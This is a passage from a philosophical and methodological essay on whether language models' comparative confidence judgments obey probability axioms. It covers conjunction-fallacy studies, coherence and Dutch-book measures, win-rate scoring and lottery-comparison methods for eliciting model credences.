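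A newer paper, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), found the same contrast using direct comparisons. It tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev was given a description of a person and asked whether it was more probable that the person had a certain occupation or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem, but chose wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version, with an average reported confidence above 94%.

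They then wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, the wording, the language and how plausible the extra detail was. Jev ranked the conjunction above its part in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. Its accuracy also depended on the order of the options, averaging 40% when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, swapping the options changed the accuracy from 0% to 100%.

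The 54% depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote, so it is not a general error rate, and 500 responses to one scenario are little evidence about the next. Jev also differs from a chatbot, and TypeSafe has not published its architecture. But the result shows that a system can answer the famous problem correctly and still make confidence comparisons that no probability function fits.

A possible defence is that the wording of the question is misleading. When "she is an accountant" appears next to "she is an accountant and an activist", a reader may take the first to mean that she is an accountant but *not* an activist. The answer would then reflect that reading, and not the reader's confidence in the statements as written. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that the human error persists when experimenters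 try to rule out such readings. It is unknown whether Jev's error also persists.

Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in the 2020 election, alone and in combination, and compared its answers with those of people who had answered the same questions before the vote. GPT-5 never rated a conjunction above both of its parts, but it sometimes rated one above a single part, which is still the wrong order because a conjunction entails each of its parts. Its probabilities for an event and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites violation rates of 18.8% for GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% for people's. Some of GPT-5's errors may be imitation, because the researchers told it to answer as 553 people with the age, sex,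 education and region of the original participants.

Hasan and colleagues say that their benchmark contradicts the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent internal probability model. The benchmark is weak evidence against that idea, because they did not test GPT-5 and their questions concern a different ability.

Jhang's own experiment gives models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two statements along with their conjunction and disjunction. It asks for the four probabilities either in separate calls or all in one, and Jhang points out that asking in one call makes the rule visible. Separate numbers also vary. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave a range from 0.5% to 5%. With that much variation, two separate numbers could easily fall in the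 wrong order by chance. A pairwise question always shows both claims together, so if a model repeatedly ranks the conjunction higher, the error is harder to attribute to variation between separate estimates.

For a comparativist this is the most damaging kind of failure. It is the one that even Elliott's weakened axioms generally can't accommodate.

### What incoherent numbers imply about the order

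Most tests of coherence use numbers, and a model can fail them even if it ranks statements by confidence in a coherent order. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev and the open model Qwen3.8-27B about 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For example, a premise might entail a hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". These should sum to 1 but sum to 0.53. It is still coherent to be more confident in the second statement than in the first.

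Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Suppose they were 0.57, 0.34 and 0.23. Dividing each by 1.14 gives about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 1 and keep the same order. A strict comparativist could dismiss the excess as the result of a badly chosen scale.

Other failures do affect the order. If the label is "neutral", it isn't "entailment", so "neutral" should never get a higher probability than "not entailment". Li and colleagues found that Jev broke rules of this kind by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen in 14.5%. In each of these cases, the model ranked a claim above something it entails, as in the conjunction fallacy. Smaller violations are harder to interpret, because Jev's answers to identical questions differed by about 0.012.

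Numerical tests can also put a limit on how bad the ordering is. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return falling within a certain range the next day. They treated the answers as betting odds and calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. One model gave two non-overlapping ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. The model's ordering was still coherent, since it ranked the combined range above each of the two ranges.

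The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest number δ such that changing each stated probability by at most δ can make them all coherent. These changes can't reverse the order of two stated probabilities that differ by more than 2δ, so a single probability function agrees with the model about which event is more likely in every such pair.

GPT-OSS-120B had an average δ of about 0.002, so on a typical day it could misorder two events only if their probabilities differed by 0.004 or less. For Mistral Small 3.2, δ was about 0.2, so the order is guaranteed only when the probabilities differ by more than 0.4. Its ordering may be better than that, but we can't tell from δ alone. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also make δ about ten times as large, which would weaken the guarantee.

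In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to read probabilities from the internal states of 12 models. They wanted to know whether a model's belief in one statement survives when the model considers others, so they also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P". One of their conditions for coherence is that such a sentence should not get a higher probability of truth than P, because it counts as true only if P is true. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median correction needed was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subject areas.

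This is encouraging but limited evidence about ordering. The correction is an average over nine numbers, so a single number might need a correction up to three times as large. The researchers also checked statements two at a time, and every pair could be coherent even if no single function fits them all. They trained the probes on sentences labelled according to the same logic, so some of the coherence may come from the labels.

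### A direct test

A direct test would use only comparisons. The treaty example has eight claims and four possible cases. A probability function gives each case a weight: *p* for Paris and summer, *q* for Paris only, *r* for summer only and *s* for neither.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | p + q |
| Summer | p + r |
| Not in Paris | r + s |
| Not in summer | q + s |
| Paris and summer | p |
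| Paris but not summer | q |
| Summer but not Paris | r |
| Paris or summer, or both | p + q + r |

Eight claims make 28 pairs. For each pair, a researcher would ask the model which claim it is more confident in, once in each order, making 56 questions. She would keep the judgments that stay the same in both orders and report separately how many change.

The next step is to look for weights that fit. Every judgment becomes an inequality. If the model is more confident in "Paris" than in "summer", then p + q must exceed p + r, so q must exceed r. A computer looks for four weights that are zero or more, add up to 1 and satisfy every inequality by the widest possible margin ε:

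maximise ε, subject to p(X) − p(Y) ≥ ε for every judgment X ≻ Y

This is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Some probability function strongly agrees with the model's judgments if and only if the best margin is above zero.

Suppose three of the judgments are

1. "Paris" ≻ "summer"
2. "summer but not Paris" ≻ "Paris but not summer"
3. "not in summer" ≻ "not in Paris"

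The first and third inequalities require q to exceed r, and the second requires r to exceed q. Adding the first two gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin is possible.

A good measure of consistency is the smallest number of judgments that must be dropped before some probability function fits the rest. A simple pass or fail would be too harsh, because one stray answer is enough to fail. Here the number is one, because dropping the second judgment is enough. Dropping only the first would leave the second in conflict with the third. Finding the smallest set is harder than solving the linear program, because it also involves choosing which judgments to keep, but it is still easy with 28 judgments.

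In 11 of the 28 pairs, one claim entails the other. Whenever the model judges the stronger claim more likely, that judgment must be discarded. A model that chose at random would get half of these pairs wrong, so it would lose at least 5.5 judgments on average. A model that always picked the longer claim would lose at least six, because it would rank "Paris and summer" above "Paris" and make five similar mistakes.

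The other 17 pairs are more revealing, because a model can answer some of the first 11 by spotting the word "and" and applying a rule it learned from textbooks. For a pair like "Paris" and "summer", logic requires the model to give matching answers to three differently worded questions, but it doesn't determine which word is more likely.

Wording could still cause failures. Li and colleagues worded the same proposition in two ways, as "not" one label and as "either" of the other two, and the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with several phrasings, including "Paris, whether or not it was summer", which rules out the reading that might excuse a conjunction error. The test should also cover many treaties and other subjects, since eight claims about one event are weak evidence about a model's confidence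 in general.

Four cases are too few to test for an ordering that satisfies de Finetti's axioms but breaks Scott's, like the voter's. Such an ordering needs at least five mutually exclusive possibilities, which make 30 claims and 435 pairs of them, even without the certain and impossible claims. The failure would also be hard to tell from noise, because it can depend on a single close comparison, as the voter's does.

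Nobody appears to have published this test for a language model. Imperatrice and colleagues collected direct comparisons, but only between a conjunction and one of its parts. Andrews and Sarkar used a full set of related events and a linear program, but they asked for numbers instead of comparisons. Their 14 events are all the possible claims about which of four ranges a return will fall into, except the certain and impossible ones. One way to run the test would be to ask models to compare the events in each of the 91 pairs.

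## Could the ordering yield numerical credences?

If a model passed this test, at least one probability function would fit its confidence ordering. But many functions can fit the same ordering, as the game-show contestant's case showed, so assigning a single number requires further information. Researchers could measure how often the model picks one claim over another, or ask it to compare claims with lotteries. Without such information, they can only give a range of credences.

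### Win rates are not credences

Shrivastava and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn confidence comparisons into scores based on how often one answer beats another. The scores look like credences, especially after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, but a win rate measures how reliably the model picks the same claim, which need not depend on how much more confident it is in that claim. A model that always picks the claim it is more confident in will choose the first of two claims every time, whether its credences in them are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.49.

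The problem is clearest when a model's choices are perfectly consistent. Take three answers, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C, once each. The fit then has a finite solution only because of the penalty that Shrivastava and colleagues add for extreme scores. With that penalty, a computer minimises

−log(probability of the results) + (λ/2) Σ θ_i²

where θ_i is the logarithm of answer i's strength and λ is the size of the penalty. For the three answers, different penalties give these results:

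| λ | A's strength divided by B's | A, rescaled | B, rescaled | C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |

The model's choices are the same in every row, so the differences in spacing come entirely from the penalty. Asking each question ten times and always getting the same answer has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. When Shrivastava and colleagues had a small separate set of questions, they used it to tune settings like λ. This tuning makes sense for spotting mistakes, but it doesn't make the spacing a fact about the model's confidence.

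Rescaling also makes each score depend on the other answers in the set. If someone adds a fourth answer that loses to all the others, C's score rises above 0 even though the model's confidence in C hasn't changed.

Win rates would reveal ratios of confidence if the model chose between claims in proportion to its credences:

P(A over B) = c_A / (c_A + c_B)

A model that picked A 80% of the time would then be four times as confident in A as in B. Comparing a claim with its negation would give the credence itself, because the two credences add up to 1. This calculation is very close to the formula Hofweber and colleagues apply to "yes" and "no", and it needs the same kind of justification.

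The assumption also makes the supposed ratio of credences depend on temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a win rate of 80% to 94% and the ratio from 4 to 16, so the formula can be right at only one temperature. A further problem is that the assumption requires the model to be incoherent. If the model has a credence of 0.6 in "the treaty was signed in Paris" and 0.3 in "it was signed in Paris in summer", the formula predicts that it will rank the second claim higher a third of the time. A model that always followed the laws of probability would never do this, because the second claim entails the first.

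A formula based on odds avoids the second problem in the case of certainty, since a certain claim would never lose to an uncertain one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use such a formula for decisions. They tell a model to act only if an event is more likely than some threshold τ, or they give it a bet or a set of costs that implies the same threshold. If z is the model's degree of belief in the event, they assume that

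log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of τ)

If α is 0 and β is 1, a model that acts 80% of the time when the threshold is one half has a degree of belief of 0.8. But α and β have to be estimated, and β differs between models. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models switched more sharply at a threshold, which corresponds to a higher β. With β at 10, a model whose degree of belief is 0.6 would act about 98% of the time at the same threshold. So as a model becomes more reliable, its choice frequencies reveal less about how far its belief is from the threshold, and the point at which it switches becomes more informative.

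### Comparing a claim with a lottery

A researcher can look for that switching point directly. She describes a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, and asks the model whether it is more confident that the Danube is longer than the Rhine or that the winner will be among k given tickets. She starts with k = 50 and halves the remaining interval after each answer.

| Tickets | More confident in | Credence in the claim |
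|---|---|---|
| 50 | the claim | 0.50 to 1 |
| 75 | the lottery | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 62 | the claim | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| 68 | the claim | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| 71 | the claim | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| 73 | the claim | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| 74 | the lottery | 0.73 to 0.74 |

Seven comparisons per claim are always enough for 100 tickets, because seven halvings can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 intervals. Ten are enough for 1,000 tickets. With 100 tickets, the method takes 700 questions for 100 claims, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, and it gives numbers as well as an order. It is a finite version of Koopman's method and of the construction in Neth's theorem.

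The method assumes that the model itself treats the tickets as equally likely, so it isn't enough for the prompt to call the lottery fair. A definition associated with Laplace takes the probability of an event to be its share of the "equally possible" cases. Critics usually object that this is circular, because "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable". In *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, Neth (2019) avoids the circularity by counting cases as equal when the agent judges them equally probable, and he uses an idea of Ramsey's to test this without numbers. If someone wants a prize but doesn't care whether she gets it when E happens or when E doesn't happen, she must consider the two equally probable. A researcher could similarly ask a model whether it is more confident that the winning ticket is among 1 to 50 or among 51 to 100, and then compare other groups of equal size. This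 check matters because Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favour "heads" even when the prompt describes a coin as fair.

Neth also explains why asking for a price is a worse method. Bob knows that a coin is fair, but he dislikes risk so much that he would pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Inferring his credence from that price would give 0.1 instead of 0.5. If he has to choose between two bets that both pay a dollar, he faces a risk either way, and on Neth's theory he will choose the one he considers more likely to pay. So asking an agent to choose between bets can show which outcome it considers more likely if both bets have the same prize, at least when the agent cares about the prize.

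Equal prizes don't remove every bias. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem, in which many people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with unknown proportions. Yet they don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. A model that showed the same pattern would choose the lottery over any claim whose chances are unclear. Running the method on a claim and its negation would reveal this, because the two numbers would add up to less than 1.

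The other assumption is that the model has one ordering over claims and lotteries together, and that this ordering obeys the axioms. A model that is more confident in a claim than in 70 tickets must also be more confident in it than in 60, which the halving procedure never checks. By quasi-additivity, if "the treaty was signed in Paris" ties with 30 tickets and "it was signed in London" ties with 20, then "it was signed in Paris or London" should tie with 50. If it ties with 65, the method still gives each claim a number, but the numbers are not probabilities. So seven comparisons determine a credence only if the model passes tests that take many more.

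### Errors and changes of mind

Halving is also fragile, because one wrong answer at 50 tickets puts every later question in the wrong half of the scale. It is safer to ask about a range of ticket numbers many times, in both orders, and find the number at which the model picks the lottery half the time. If it picks the lottery in 8 of 20 trials with 70 tickets and in 14 of 20 with 80, a straight line between the two points reaches 10 of 20 at about 73 tickets.

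In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to measure the probabilities that models associate with words. A model chose between, say, a 70% chance of winning a sum of money and a chance of winning the same sum that the prompt described only as "likely". They took the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time as its number for "likely". This seems to be the closest published use of reference lotteries on language models, although it measures the meaning of a word, not confidence in a claim.

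The paper also reports a separate test with stated chances. Two of the seven models chose so erratically that prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, could not reliably describe their choices. A researcher should therefore check that a model can compare two lotteries, such as 60 tickets against 50, before asking it to compare claims with lotteries.

A model's confidence can also change between questions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A researcher who asks the lottery questions in separate conversations, with the model reasoning afresh in each, may therefore combine answers from several states of belief. If she asks them all in one conversation,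 the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. A better option is to have the model reason once, then ask each question as the next message in a separate copy of that conversation.

Finally, the result could depend on the choice of lottery. *On a generalised form of subjective probability* (Bowater 2018) makes this point about a wider theory of probability, in which the numbers generally depend on the set of reference events. To check this for a model, one could repeat the measurement with a partly shaded spinning wheel. If the axioms hold and the model treats equal parts of the wheel as equally likely, both methods should give the same number.

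Nobody appears to have used lottery comparisons to measure a model's confidence in ordinary claims and compared the results with both its stated confidence and its token probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues compared their scores only with stated confidence. The two existing measures already differ. In an experiment reported in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in its stated confidence. It isn't settled which measure is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that their ranking can change with the way one measures them, even when the answer is the same. If lottery comparisons agreed with only one, that alone wouldn't establish which was the model's credence.

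### Does the number come first?

The main objection to the lottery method is that the question contains numbers. When asked to compare the Danube claim with 73 tickets out of 100, a model might first estimate that the claim is 74% likely and then compare that number with 73. The numerical estimate would explain the comparative answer, whereas comparativists hold that comparative confidence explains numerical credence.

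This objection matters if the method is meant to show that a model's credences come from its comparisons, but someone who only wants to know the number can ignore it.

Training can make the number come first. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models evidence about an event and asked them to choose between acting and holding back. In one case, offering a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Offering support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

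100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

Without extra training, the models changed their stated probabilities when the costs appeared, and they chose actions that didn't follow from those probabilities. The researchers then trained one version of each model to write down the probability it had given before seeing the costs, calculate which action was better, and choose it. In a model that follows this training, the number comes before the choice, at least in its written reasoning. The same could happen with lottery questions, so whether numbers or comparisons come first may vary between models.

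For models without this training, the best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, 3 asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred for each case predicted both kinds of answer well. The stated number alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

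Smolin and Wilder say that a model need not reach its answers by producing a numerical degree of belief and then applying a rule to it, although the stronger models behaved more as if they did. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. The results don't show that choices alone can yield numerical credences, because the researchers used the stated number to set the scale of the inferred belief. The results would also fit if numbers produced the choices, or if comparisons or some other state produced both.

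The researcher could remove the digits from the prompt by replacing the tickets with a shaded wheel or a run of coin tosses, but this would help only a little, because the model could still estimate a number for each side of the comparison. She could also test claims for which the model states the same confidence, such as 90%. If the model switches at different numbers of tickets for different claims, in the order that direct comparisons between the claims would predict, the stated number can't be the source of the comparisons, though a more precise number that the model doesn't state still could be.

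A better experiment would change one kind of answer and see whether the other changes too. A researcher could train a copy of the model to state probabilities about 20 points lower for claims about geography, with no comparisons in the training data. She would then ask the copy to compare geographical claims with lotteries and with historical claims. If its comparisons depend on the same numbers as its stated probabilities, it should switch from the geographical claim to the lottery at about 20 fewer tickets, and it should rank geographical claims below some historical claims that it used to rank lower. If the model compares claims without using numbers, its comparisons between geography and history should stay the same. The lottery comparisons might still change, because the tickets could prompt the model to produce a number.

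She trains a second copy the opposite way, on comparisons that favour history over geography and contain no numbers, and checks whether its stated probabilities for geography fall. A comparativist should expect changes in the comparisons to affect the numbers more than the reverse. If the effects are equally strong in both directions, a common source for both is more likely.

If neither kind of training affects the other kind of answer, the result is hard to interpret. The first copy may have learned only to subtract 20 just before stating a number, while its comparisons still use the original number. To rule this out, the researcher could find the internal activity that predicts the stated probability of a claim, alter it directly, and see whether the model's comparisons change too.

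### Working with a range

An ordering can be useful even without lotteries. Suppose a machine has stopped and exactly one of three parts is at fault. A mechanic asks a language model which one it is. The model is more confident that the fault is in the pump than in the valve, and more confident that it is in the valve than in the sensor. It is also more confident that the fault is in the valve or the sensor than in the pump. This ordering is the same as the contestant's, so the probability that the pump is at fault lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and the probability that the valve is at fault lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

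If each part takes equally long to check, the mechanic should check the pump first, then the valve, then the sensor. Every probability function that fits the ordering supports this plan. But if the pump takes 60 minutes and the valve 45, she should check the pump before the valve only if the pump is more than about 1.33 times (60/45) as likely to be at fault. The ordering doesn't settle whether it is, because it fits both probabilities of 0.45 for the pump and 0.35 for the valve, which favour checking the valve first, and probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, which favour checking the pump first.

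The range can also be enough to decide whether to order a new pump now. Suppose ordering it now saves £100 if the pump is at fault and wastes some money if it isn't.

| Money wasted if the pump is fine | Order if the pump's probability exceeds | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|
| £25 | 0.20 | order |
| £70 | 0.41 | undecided |
| £120 | 0.55 | don't order |

In the middle case, the expected result of ordering lies anywhere from a loss of about £13 to a gain of £15. A cautious mechanic might decline, but the model's confidence ordering doesn't require her to. She could instead ask the model whether it is more confident in the pump than in 42 tickets out of 100. If it is, she should order. A single well-chosen comparison may be enough, because she only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on.

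She can also update the range when she learns something. If she finds that the sensor works, the probability that the pump is at fault must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. She needs the whole set of functions to work this out, because the separate ranges for the pump and the valve overlap and so don't even show on their own that the pump is more likely to be at fault. Elliott points out that the range of values for each proposition can be the same under different sets of functions, and so warns against confusing the set with these ranges.

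Ranges are much less useful for unrelated claims. Suppose a model ranks its answers to 250 unrelated quiz questions. One probability function that fits the ranking makes every answer at least 95% likely to be right, and another makes every answer at most 5% likely to be right. A user who has time to check 20 answers can use the ranking to decide which to check first, but she can't tell whether any of the 250 are probably wrong. Asking whether the model is more confident in each answer or in its negation would show which answers it rates as more likely than not. Narrowing the ranges further would require comparing the answers with lotteries or something similar.

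Asking more questions won't always narrow the range, because someone may have no more precise opinion to report. One of Elliott's examples is the claim that the world's population in 2100 will be over 12 billion. Someone might be more confident in this than in 5 tickets out of 100 and less confident in it than in 60, but have no view about how it compares with 30. If a model were in the same position, forcing it to choose at every number of tickets would still produce a switching point, and the resulting number would be more precise than the model's confidence. Changing one claim slightly, as in the earlier test with copper and nickel prices, could help reveal that the model has no more precise opinion.

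### Measuring credences and grounding them

Suppose the lottery method worked perfectly, and a model's answers implied a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow. Neth distinguishes two readings of this result. On a realist reading, the model already has a credence of 0.3, and the comparisons measure it. On a constructivist reading, having a credence of 0.3 is nothing more than having a pattern of attitudes that yields this number. The mathematics is the same on both readings. Neth suggests combining the two readings, so that comparisons are psychologically real and numbers are only a "representational device" for describing them.

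Comparativism about a model therefore requires, in addition to a successful measurement, that the model's comparisons stay the same when the wording, the order of the options or the stakes change. The stakes matter because Yamin and colleagues' small models stated different numbers when stakes were introduced, even though the evidence stayed the same. A researcher could test comparisons in the same way by asking the model which of two events it is more confident in, first with no decision attached and then with a decision that depends on the answer.

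These comparisons would also have to explain what the model does, including the numbers it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a stated probability as the belief behind a model's decisions. First, the decisions must contain no information about the truth beyond what the stated probability provides. If a model gives many patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but recommends treatment more often for those who have it, it must be using information that the 30% leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has the disease. Both conditions are needed, because a model that stated numbers and chose actions at random would meet the first. In four medical settings, the researchers found that models' stated probabilities left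 out some information, but that the gaps were small for the strongest models.

One could apply the same conditions to a claim's place in a model's confidence ordering. If the model ranks two patients as equally likely to have the disease but treats them differently in a way that tracks which of them has it, the ordering leaves something out. A strict comparativist faces a further test, like the one in Sally's bets on the horses. If a model's ordering stays the same, including its comparisons with lotteries, but its bets change in a way that only a change in its strength of belief could explain, its credences don't consist in that ordering.

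Passing these tests wouldn't establish comparativism, because a model whose credences were basic could pass them too. The training experiment is more relevant because it can show whether changing the comparisons changes the numbers. If both depend on some third state, the lottery method could still measure the model's credences accurately, but the comparisons would be evidence of those credences rather than what they consist in.
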